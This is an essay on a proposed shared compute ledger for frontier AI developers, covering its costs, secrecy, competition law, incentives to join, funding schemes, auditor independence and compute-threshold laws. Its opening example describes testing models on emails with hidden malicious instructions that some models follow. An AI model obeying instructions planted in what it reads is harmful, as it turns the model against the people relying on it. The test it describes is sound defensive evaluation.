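Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI models to sort its email. According to the ledger, Model X took 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and Model Y took 3 × 10²⁶. The hospital can guess that Model Y is more capable, but it would learn more by trying both on a few hundred of its own messages. Now suppose an independent tester sends each model 1,000 emails containing hidden malicious instructions. Model X follows the instructions in two of the emails, and Model Y follows them in 20. That result could easily change the hospital's choice, because it directly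 measures a risk the hospital is worried about.

Compute figures matter much more to regulators, who can use them as an early warning. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that a high threshold spares small companies and academic researchers. But a hospital buys a finished model, so it has no use for an early warning and doesn't care who is spared.

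In the supply-chain illustration, raising the accuracy of buyers' information from 60% to 80% was worth 10 per customer. If a compute figure raised accuracy only to 62%, the gain would be 1, less than the 6 that the two firms would pay. A compute ledger would probably not be worth building for customers alone.

Most of the benefit therefore goes to downstream users, but mainly to governments and the public. Its size is very uncertain because it depends on how often the ledger would help someone prevent serious harm. Customers would get more use from the checkpoint fingerprints.

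### Running costs and secrets

Keeping the records would be cheap by the industry's standards. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. If Anthropic alone paid for a ledger costing $50 million a year, it would spend about 0.125% of that amount.

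Verification becomes expensive when it slows the chips. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. At the company's current rate of spending, a method that slowed this work by 5% would cost more than $1 billion a year.

The harm from revealing strategy is harder to estimate. A rival that could read all of Developer A's entries would see when Developer A started its latest large run, how much of its capacity it had committed, and whether it was moving compute from initial training to reinforcement learning. Outsiders already know or can estimate some companies' total compute, but how that compute is divided is still mostly secret.

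Anthropic's prospectus shows how one company treats this distinction. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) note in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that over 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes from sales of its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud marketplaces. Yet the company did not disclose how much it earned through each of the three, how much it paid each one, or what percentage of its chips were of each type. A ledger entry would consist largely of details like these.

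Developers have kept other information secret even when the law required them to publish it. The EU's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. It reviewed five from other developers, and four met the required standard. Some of these came from small open-source teams, so the work involved can't be what stops the large companies. The paper attributes the industry's growing secrecy to competition and fear of liability. A FLOP total should be less sensitive than training data, which can expose a developer to copyright claims.

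Research on supply chains suggests that a shared record can hurt the firms that use it. *Supply Chain Transparency and Blockchain Design* (Cui, Gaur and Liu, 2020) models a manufacturer with limited capacity that supplies competing buyers. The blockchain in the model can show buyers the manufacturer's costs and one another's orders. All the firms gain if the manufacturer has enough capacity for everyone, but if capacity is only moderately large, the manufacturer has to compensate the buyers for taking part.

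If capacity is small, showing buyers one another's orders lowers the supply chain's total profit. Buyers who can't see these orders tend to order too much, hoping to secure a larger share. The manufacturer and the buyers each add a markup, which makes the final price too high and sales too low, and the excess orders partly offset this. When the orders become visible, buyers stop ordering too much and sales fall further.

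AI developers also compete for a scarce input. Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, and a ledger listing every developer's chips would show each company how much compute its rivals had secured. The comparison is imperfect because a ledger entry describes chips already in use, not a pending order. Cui and colleagues suggest an access-control layer when capacity is small that lets buyers see the manufacturer's costs but not one another's orders. A compute ledger could similarly show chip-hours to the auditor but not to rivals.

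### Competition law

Sharing compute data with rivals could also create legal problems. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that an agreement to slow AI development could look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Existing law on joint research offers only partial protection.

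A ledger could help companies enforce an agreement to restrict output, though it does not restrict output by itself. Cartel members need to know when one of them is cheating, and they would see that in a shared record of training runs.

In 2014, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without raising competition concerns, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. They distinguished this from information about prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans. Among the ledger's fields, a checkpoint fingerprint seems closer to the technical information, since a rival would learn nothing about the business from it. Chip-hours reveal something about costs, and a forecast entered before a run is a strategic plan. Some of the fields most useful to a regulator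 are therefore the riskiest for competitors to exchange directly.

Companies also have little official guidance on cooperating with competitors. *The “Safety” Cartel*, published in the newsletter aicentral, reports that US authorities withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024. They began an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May, but had issued nothing when the piece was published. By October, the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance. Developers could also describe a plan to the department through its business-review process and learn whether it currently intends to challenge the plan.

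Lawyers disagree about how serious the risk is. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge argues that the developers have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down. He says competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its stated purpose. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and increase output.

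Clubic also describes a European case in which carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. Similarly, AI developers could share ledger records legitimately and still be penalized if they used them to coordinate their products.

Developers would probably struggle to obtain a special antitrust exemption. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to let them coordinate a slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that combining regulation with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning shielding the companies from competition. Amodei had asked for a narrower waiver, but PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes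 resistance to that too, including from some smaller technology companies.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a more limited exemption. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, it would cover information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Training compute is not on the list. The article also reports that OpenAI does not think it needs a waiver for its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which do not appear to involve a broader agreement to slow or halt development.

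The legal risk should be much lower if developers send their records to a regulator or an independent auditor and cannot read one another's entries. However, access to rivals' records may be developers' best reason to join.

### Prices and margins

The supply-chain model assumes that competition keeps prices close to the cost of production. That assumption poorly describes frontier AI in 2026, when only a handful of companies sold the most capable models and Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of the year, Anthropic kept 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Also subtracting partner fees and marketing would reduce the 2026 figure to 66 cents.

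Anthropic could easily afford to keep compute records. Its second-quarter revenue was about $46 billion at an annual rate, so a price increase of roughly 0.1% would raise $50 million if sales stayed the same. But its margin on those sales also has to pay for training and research, which were the main reason for its operating loss. Competition also still matters. Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, partly through a lower price.

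However, a company that can afford the ledger may not recover its cost. If it already charges the most profitable price, raising that price to cover higher overheads won't earn it more. It can profitably charge more only if customers value the product more, as they do in Iyengar and colleagues' 2024 model of a manufacturer with no competitors.

Developers probably can't recover the cost by charging customers more, even with considerable pricing power, because AI customers learn so little from compute figures. A bank might pay extra for proof that it is using the model that passed a safety test, but a developer could provide that proof without disclosing any compute figures.

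### Reputation and the threat of harsher law

Anthropic already publishes some compute data that no law seems to require, which suggests that it expects some benefit. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company will publish its measures of AI development regularly. In the sample week, safety work used 6% of Anthropic's research compute overall and 12% of the compute for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic called these figures conservative because when work helped safety and capabilities equally, it counted that work as capabilities work.

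A company that publishes numbers so easy to criticize probably wants a reputation for openness. But it can still choose its own measures and stop publishing them when they become embarrassing. A shared ledger would make both harder and would let readers compare developers directly, which would help some developers' reputations and hurt others'.

Developers might also join to prevent a harsher law. This is a weak reason in the United States for now. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked. A serious accident could change that, and developers with a working ledger could then ask Congress to make it the legal standard. But a plaintiff might use the same records against developers in court, so their lawyers could advise against keeping more than necessary.

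### The value of seeing a rival's record

Assurance about rivals is a stronger reason to join. A Tom's Hardware article on Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI reports that the company would pause development only if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as an industry-wide problem. Everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but a company that slows down alone could lose the race.

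A developer that would join its rivals in slowing down could therefore benefit a great deal from seeing their records. A developer determined to go as fast as possible would mostly use the records to improve its strategy, which would hurt its rivals.

A simple game shows how access to the ledger affects the decision to join. Developers A and B each decide whether to keep compute records, without knowing what the other will do. Seeing the other's record adds 5 to a developer's payoff, in arbitrary units, and keeping its own subtracts 3. The table gives Developer A's payoff.

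| Developer A's choice | Open ledger, B records | Open ledger, B does not | Contributors only, B records | Contributors only, B does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 2 | −3 | 2 | −3 |
| Do not record | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the ledger is open to everyone, Developer A can read Developer B's record without keeping its own. Developer A is therefore better off by 3 if it doesn't record, whatever Developer B does. The same is true for Developer B, so neither records and both get 0, although each would get 2 if both recorded. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the Axios headline refers to.

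If only contributors can read the ledger, Developer A has to record to see Developer B's entry. Let p be the probability that Developer B joins. Developer A's average result from recording is:

> 5p − 3

Not recording gives 0, so recording is worthwhile if p is at least 60%. Both developers will join if each is confident enough that the other will, and both will stay out if neither is. They can solve this by agreeing that the ledger will start only after both have signed up. A developer then has nothing to lose by signing, because it no longer loses 3 if the other stays out.

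Getting five developers to join is harder. Suppose Developer A benefits only if the other four all join, and those four decide independently. Each would have to be about 88% likely to join for the chance of all four joining to reach 60%.

Poor verification also weakens the incentive to record. If Developer B might be hiding a data centre, seeing its record could be worth only 2.5 to Developer A instead of 5. Recording would then never be worthwhile for Developer A, even if Developer B were certain to join. The checks on a developer's total capacity therefore help with adoption as well as enforcement.

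The game so far leaves out the harm to Developer A when Developer B reads its record. If this harm lowers Developer A's result by another 1, its average result is 4p − 3, and it will join only if Developer B is at least 75% likely to join. If the harm is greater than 2, Developer A will stay out even if Developer B is certain to join. An auditor could prevent most of this harm by reading the full records and telling each developer only whether the other had kept to an agreed limit. The developers would learn less, but they would have less reason to worry about competition law.

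Cooperation is easier when the game repeats over many periods, because each developer can stop recording if the other does. Even with an open ledger, Developer A might prefer gaining 2 in every period to gaining 5 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation works if A values each period at least 60% as much as the one before. A patient company probably would, but one that expected the next model to decide the race would have little reason to care about later periods.

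If only developers could read the ledger, most of those it is meant to help would not see the information. Regulators and researchers could also have access without weakening developers' incentive to join, provided they did not share the records with developers that had not joined.

### The employees' letter

The clearest evidence that people inside the companies want to solve this problem is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter in which employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later passed 1,300. Senior signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

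OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape the letter's language, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Their statement supports the idea that assurance about rivals is valuable, at least to many of the people who build the models.

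But signing the letter committed the companies to very little. As thezvi points out, it called for preparation, not an immediate slowdown, so even people who doubted that it was time to slow down could sign. IFP notes that the letter's request is broad enough to cover many policies. A compute ledger could be one of them, but the letter does not single it out or require any company to provide its records.

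### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies went further and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company promised to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use
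- have an internal team check that these controls work
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the process

None of these promises commits a company to sharing compute records. The auditor would examine whether safety controls work, and would report to the company's board, not to its competitors or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball found no announced means of enforcement.

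The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards for safer systems. They could use those meetings to agree on a common way to count compute or a format for ledger entries. But Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting without signing. Their companies rent chips to frontier developers, so a ledger meant to account for all of a developer's capacity would need their records too.

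Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators comes closer to a commitment on compute. Anthropic says evaluators from several organisations will monitor measures such as those it published in September, which include how it allocates its compute. But the plan does not commit Anthropic to giving rivals or regulators a record of individual training runs.

Anthropic announced the plan without making it conditional on its rivals doing the same. In the two-developer game, a company that records alone loses 3, so Anthropic presumably expects a gain in reputation to offset the loss or thinks this kind of disclosure will do it little harm. The second explanation seems more likely, because a breakdown of one week's compute would reveal much less to a competitor than a complete record of training runs.

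## Transfers: having those who benefit pay

People who gain from a ledger could pay the companies that keep it. If the ledger is worth more than it costs, some payment will leave both sides better off, and Iyengar and colleagues propose transfers on this basis for their supply-chain model. In the 2020 working paper, each consumer pays a fee, κ (the Greek letter kappa), for access to the blockchain, and each firm that adopts it receives a payment, t. The fees exactly cover the payments, so with m firms and both amounts measured per consumer:

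> κ = m × t

### The fee and the payment

In the two-firm illustration, joining costs each firm 3 per consumer, and the ledger is worth 10 to each consumer. A firm won't join for less than 3 per consumer, and a consumer won't pay more than 10 in total. If each consumer pays each firm the same amount t, any t between 3 and 5 works, and the choice only determines how firms and consumers split the surplus of 4 per consumer.

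| Payment to each firm (t) | Fee per consumer (κ) | Gain for each firm | Gain for each consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The 2020 working paper sets the fee with a formula:

> κ = δ × (1 − 0.5^(m−1)) × (H − L)

Here δ is the improvement in the signals' accuracy, and H − L is the extra value of a good product. If each firm is equally likely to be good or bad, 0.5^(m−1) is the chance that all the signals agree, in which case the consumer has to guess and better signals don't help. For two firms, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10, so each firm receives 5 and consumers give up their whole gain.

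With five firms, the fee is 18.75, or 3.75 per firm, which still covers each firm's cost of 3. With seven, the fee is 19.7, but the firms' total cost is 21. The gain never exceeds 20, while each additional firm adds 3 to the cost, so a large enough group shouldn't build this ledger, no matter who pays.

The formula comes from a version of the model with fixed prices. It equals the consumers' gain as long as all firms charge the same price. The 2023 paper keeps transfers but lets firms compete on price, so the right amounts may differ.

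Charging consumers their whole gain is also risky, because nobody knows δ exactly. If the ledger improved accuracy by only 0.15, consumers would gain 7.5 and refuse to pay 8 or 10, but a fee of 6 would still work.

The payment has to reward manufacturers for joining, regardless of how much they sell, as a lump sum would. If it depended on sales, competing manufacturers would cut prices to sell more, just as they pass on production savings in Wang's model, and would still be unable to pay for the ledger.

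### Charging the readers of a training ledger

A training ledger is much harder to fund this way, because customers learn little from compute figures. If each customer in the illustration gained only 1, the two firms would still need 6. Someone else would have to contribute the other 5, and the obvious candidates are governments and the public.

Many of these beneficiaries buy nothing from a developer. Suppose a regulator notices a large training run in the ledger, orders tests, and so prevents a cyberattack on a hospital. The patients benefit, but they will probably never know it and have no reason to pay a fee. A government could pay on their behalf out of taxes, but it could not tax people abroad, who might benefit just as much.

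The operator can't charge for the public fields either, since anyone can copy them. It could charge for the closed fields, or for a service such as having an auditor confirm that the model a bank uses is the one that passed a safety test.

Paying developers is awkward to defend too. Taxpayers might reasonably ask why companies that spend billions on compute need help with a ledger costing $50 million. The public should probably pay for the ledger if it is a public service, but developers should pay if it guards against a danger they create, as a factory pays for its own smoke filters.

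*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023), a proposal about training data, is closer to the second view. It argues that AI companies profit from material the public created while leaving others to deal with harms such as unemployment. It proposes that a public trust control the data and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. Money would flow from developers to the public, the reverse of a subsidy.

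The best argument for paying developers is that payment may be the quickest way to get shared records where no law requires them. But a company that expects to be paid has a reason to exaggerate its costs and to withhold information it would otherwise have published for free. Anthropic, for example, has published some of its compute figures without being paid to.

The payment might also have to be very large if it covered slower training as well as record-keeping. The cost of revealing a training plan to rivals is even harder to estimate, so it makes more sense to share such details only with the auditor than to compensate developers for exposing them.

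### Who could pay, and in what form

| Source | How it would work | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access fees | Readers pay for closed fields or for answers from the auditor | The people who use the record pay | Reaches few beneficiaries |
| Levy on model sales | Developers pay a share of revenue into a fund for those that keep records | Collects from nearly all customers | Needs a law and may miss foreign sellers |
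| Insurers' discounts | Developers with good records pay lower premiums | Needs no new public body | Depends on records predicting claims |
| Public money | A government pays for the ledger or its auditors | Covers people who buy nothing | Depends on yearly budgets |
| Philanthropy | Foundations pay for tools, prizes or a pilot | Can start quickly | May not last |
| Chips | Developers receive computing time in return for records | Valuable when chips are scarce | May speed up the work the ledger is meant to monitor |
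| Legal protection | A law shields participants from some lawsuits | Costs the government little cash | People who might have sued bear the cost |

A levy comes closest to the scheme in the model. Chan and colleagues cite a Canadian levy on cassettes and CDs whose proceeds go to Canadian artists. They also point out that a share of revenue grows as AI does more valuable work, and that governments could introduce it immediately.

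In a competitive market, a levy could succeed where a price increase by a single firm fails. If every seller owes the same share of each sale, prices rise together and customers pay most of the levy.

The fund can also reward those that join. Suppose five developers each owe the fund $10 million a year, and those that keep records divide the $50 million equally. Keeping records costs each of them $8 million. If the other four have joined, the fifth receives $10 million for joining and is $2 million better off than if it stayed out. If fewer have joined, its share is larger. Each developer is therefore better off joining, whatever the others do.

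The levy's main weakness is that it could miss some developers. Foreign developers that did not owe it could charge less than those that did, and a company that gave away an open model would have no sales to tax. The trust that Chan and colleagues propose would have bargaining power because developers need its data. A ledger offers nothing that developers need for training, so a legislature would have to impose the levy.

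Insurers will offer a discount only if good records lower the claims they expect to pay. If a developer pays $100 million for cover and its records reduce expected claims by 2%, the insurer can offer a discount of about $2 million, much less than the $8 million in the example above. An insurer also has no reason to reward a developer for preventing losses above the policy's limit. A discount might help pay for security tests, but it is a poor way to fund protection against a catastrophe.

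Developers might value legal protection more than cash, depending on how the law is written. IFP makes this point about a bill to protect companies that share information about threats such as attempts to copy their models. Under the bill, a company that was sued could use the protection only as a defence, probably after handing over large numbers of documents. IFP wants courts to dismiss such cases promptly. Developers would presumably want equally clear wording for a ledger, but even that would not stop rivals from learning from their entries.

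### Payments that start a network and then stop

A transfer can be temporary if a ledger becomes more useful to its members as others join. In *Building a Sovereign Benchmark*, Dong and Wu (2026) study a similar problem in the market for government bonds. A bank can use a bond as security for a loan more easily when other institutions accept it too, but the bank has to maintain systems to value and handle the bond.

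If a share A of institutions use the bond in this way, each of them gains b × A, where b measures how useful the bond is as a common standard. Each institution also has its own running cost, c. It uses the bond if:

> b × A > c

Nobody wants to be the only user, so a network with no users stays without users. If the bond is useful enough, the network also has a critical mass. A network below it shrinks to nothing, and one above it grows towards a high level of use and stays there.

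The table illustrates this with invented figures. The usefulness, b, is 2.5, and the share of institutions with costs below c is c²/(1 + c²). For each share of institutions now using the bond, the other columns show the share that would choose to use it when they next reconsider.

| Share using it now | Would choose it without a payment | Would choose it with a matching payment of half the benefit |
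|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 12% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% |
| 30% | 36% | 56% |
| 50% | 61% | 78% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% |

The critical mass is 20%. A network that starts at 10% would normally shrink, because only 6% of institutions find it worthwhile at that size. A matching payment adds a fixed proportion, λ (lambda), to the benefit each user already receives from the network:

> matching payment = λ × b × A

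With λ = 0.5, the network grows from 10%, though any λ above one third would have been enough. Once use passes 20%, the government can stop paying and the network will keep growing towards 80%.

The payment corrects an externality. An institution that joins makes the network more valuable to all existing users, but ignores this benefit when deciding whether to join. At λ = 1, the payment equals the benefit the institution brings to the others, so it takes the whole gain into account.

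Temporary payments wouldn't be enough if b fell below 2 in this example, because no network of any size could then sustain itself. Dong and Wu show that such a network may still be worth more than it costs, but it would need permanent support. Their method for withdrawing payments also assumes that the bond stays equally useful throughout.

For a compute ledger, this result applies best to the assurance developers gain from one another's records. If only contributors can read those records, each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest, and payments might eventually stop. The benefits to governments and the public don't have this effect, because developers earn nothing from making the public safer. Payments for that purpose would have to continue however many developers join.

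The model also assumes a very large number of institutions. With five frontier developers, each is a fifth of the potential membership, and they could agree to start together. Matching payments would be more useful for a wider ledger that included dozens of cloud providers and smaller developers.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The US securities markets already have a large shared record, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), and a long dispute about who should pay for it. The CAT collects order and trade data so that regulators can follow activity across markets. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires the national securities exchanges and FINRA, an industry body that supervises brokers, to run it together. The CAT has 29 owners, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*.

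When the SEC approved the plan for the CAT in 2016, it expected operating costs of about $55.8 million a year. By 2025 they exceeded $248 million, more than four times the estimate, as Mondaq's *The CAT’s Ninth Life* reports. The main cause was rapid growth in trading and in the number of messages the system had to process.

The bill depended on the number of shares in completed trades. This is simple to calculate but may not match the costs each firm causes. A firm that submits thousands of orders and cancels most of them gives the system many messages to process but completes few trades.

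Control of the budget was also contentious. Each exchange has a vote on the CAT's operating committee, and critics say this gives too much influence to groups that own several exchanges. In July 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the SEC's 2023 funding order, and the long-term division of costs remained unsettled.

Meanwhile, in March 2026, the SEC approved changes to the system that it expected to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. The operators could delete data more than three years old and stop some intermediate processing, and future changes would be subject to a spending cap. Together with other savings, the changes reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate.

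In April the SEC asked for comments on almost every aspect of the system, including its purpose. The exchanges replied that there was "no realistic fallback", and some urged the SEC to take over the CAT's funding and ownership (Corso, 2026, *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool*).

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to do so. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same information as before, but to the SEC or an organisation it chose. The SEC would use money from Congress to pay its costs of using, operating and maintaining the system. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, so the existing rules still applied in December.

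The CAT was compulsory from the start, but its members still fought for years over who should pay for it. A law requiring developers to keep a compute ledger would therefore have to settle who pays. Because the industry originally paid for the CAT, the SEC had little financial reason to limit its demands for data. If the SEC pays, it will have to weigh those demands against its other spending, but the system will also depend on Congress, which could cut its budget.

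Brokers would still pay for their own reporting under the SEC's proposal. The same division would suit a compute ledger, with public money funding the shared record and its auditors and each developer paying for its own logs. This would limit how much public money subsidizes large companies. A spending cap would also be sensible, but copying the three-year limit on data could be a mistake, since a model may stay in use longer than that and later models may build on it.

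### Funding for verification technology

IFP proposes spending public and philanthropic money mainly on developing verification tools. This is easier to defend than paying developers to keep records, because many companies and governments could use the tools. IFP says most of the technology is too far from a commercial product for industry to develop alone. It also says that, even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification.

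IFP asks Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main centre for evaluating AI, at least $84 million a year. It had previously recommended the same budget with a staff of 184. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, recommended $50 million to $100 million. With this funding, CAISI could contract with frontier developers to install verification technology and to subsidise compute for their safety teams, which is the part of IFP's plan closest to a transfer.

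A new consortium of government, industry and philanthropic funders would give grants to technical teams and provide hardware for experiments. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions. IFP wants AI companies and large cloud providers to contribute some of this hardware, so they would help fund work that benefits them.

The consortium would also offer prizes, funded largely by philanthropists. A 2010 law allows federal agencies to hold competitions with prizes funded by private, non-profit sources. Small prizes would go to anyone who solved a well-defined problem, such as using a chip's power use to work out what kind of task it is performing. Funders would pay only for success, but researchers without money of their own might be unable to compete.

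In a larger contest, IFP would give each selected team a budget and a small cluster. The teams would make mock agreements about how to use their chips, and could win prizes by breaking an agreement undetected or by proving that another team had broken one. This would test the tools against people with an incentive to defeat them.

IFP also proposes a pilot data centre to test whether the tools work together at a reasonable cost, and research programmes at the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the US defence research agency. It cites Project Vela, in which DARPA's predecessor worked on ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty.

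The consortium could run on philanthropic money alone, but IFP thinks government leadership may be needed to persuade the leading AI companies to work closely together. Even with both philanthropic and government funding, these proposals mostly pay for research and prototypes, but a ledger would also need money every year for its operator and auditors.

### Paying the auditor

In the simplest arrangement, each developer hires its own auditor. The White House accord seems to allow this, since it requires an independent auditor but does not name a shared one. However, an auditor who reports a hidden training run could lose the client.

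If an audit contract brings in $5 million of profit a year and would normally last another four years, a critical report could cost the auditor $20 million. If a later check has a 10% chance of exposing the auditor's silence, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million for honesty to be more profitable. Many audit firms could not pay that much.

It would be safer if developers did not choose their own auditors. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to the chips they control, and an independent body could assign auditors at random for fixed terms. An auditor's fee would not depend on what it reported. IFP wants CAISI to organise a group of outside evaluators, so CAISI could perhaps maintain the list of auditors as well.

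A common fund would not protect auditors if developers controlled its budget, because the developers could collectively vote for cheaper, less thorough audits. The ledger's rules should set the budget by formula for several years at a time. Given the CAT's experience, the rules should also provide for an outside review of costs.

If a government funds the auditor, a developer might suspect the auditor of pursuing that government's political aims, and foreign readers might suspect it of protecting domestic companies. For an international ledger, auditors from two countries could check samples of the same records in a secure facility. This would cost more and expose secrets to more people, so it is worth doing only when neither side would trust the other's auditor.

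Fixed fees also leave auditors with little financial reason to work hard. A bonus for each false entry they find would help, but would encourage them to exaggerate small mistakes. The body that assigns the auditors could instead mix test records containing known errors into their work, pay a bonus for finding those errors, and stop using auditors who repeatedly miss them.

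## Mandates by governments, customers and gatekeepers

A developer that turns down a payment may still join a ledger if staying out would hurt it more than joining. A government can fine companies that don't report, and a large customer can buy from another developer. A gatekeeper, whose approval a product needs to reach its users, can withhold that approval. By December 2026 several governments had passed laws that refer to training compute, but none requires a shared or tamper-evident record.

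### What the laws require

| Law | Compute threshold | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | $10,000 or a year in prison, under the 1950 law it relied on | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
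| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The US order of October 2023 came closest to requiring the information a ledger would contain. Companies had to tell the federal government when they were training or planning to train a model above the threshold, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and how the model performed in safety tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total capacity. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting reports every quarter, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January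 2025, before that rule took effect.

Above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, the EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers beyond the two-week notice to the European Commission. The JRC study *Training Compute Thresholds* lists these duties, which include evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models. This is the nearest thing to a public register in any of the five laws, although the list need not include each model's training compute.

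Developers must also keep technical documentation that includes the training compute, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Downstream providers, the companies that build a model into their own products, receive different documents, which cover the model's intended tasks, number of parameters, licence and kinds of training data. These documents don't have to include the training compute or the number of training tokens, so a downstream provider can't work out the compute with the standard formula.

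California's SB 53 uses training compute to decide which developers must report, but doesn't require them to disclose how much they used. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, with details such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Every three months, they normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally. The penalties apply only to these larger developers.

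The threshold counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A company that calculates its own total as 0.95 × 10²⁶ operations doesn't report, and nobody outside the company sees the calculation. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about how they follow their frameworks, but it has no equivalent rule for compute figures.

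The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's thresholds and most of its reporting requirements, but shortens the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 72 hours. Large developers must also file a statement giving their names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but it doesn't have to mention chips or training runs. The same companies share the regulator's costs, which settles who pays. The owners of the Consolidated Audit Trail were still disputing that question after a decade.

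New York could perhaps require compute entries without a new law. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the state's new AI office can issue regulations that add reporting or publication requirements to promote safety and transparency. A developer might argue in court that requiring a detailed record of its training runs exceeds that power.

National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's registration portal is already open and that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. It advises companies to write down the assumptions behind their compute calculations, so some of the evidence for a ledger entry may soon exist in lawyers' files.

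Illinois has the strictest rules on verification. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law, SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and keep the full version for as long as the model is in use plus five years. A compute ledger could sensibly use the same retention period.

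The audit covers the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the Illinois law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Summaries of the law don't mention any requirement that the auditor recalculate training compute. But an auditor can hardly judge whether a company has complied without knowing which of its models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a careful auditor would ask to see the calculation.

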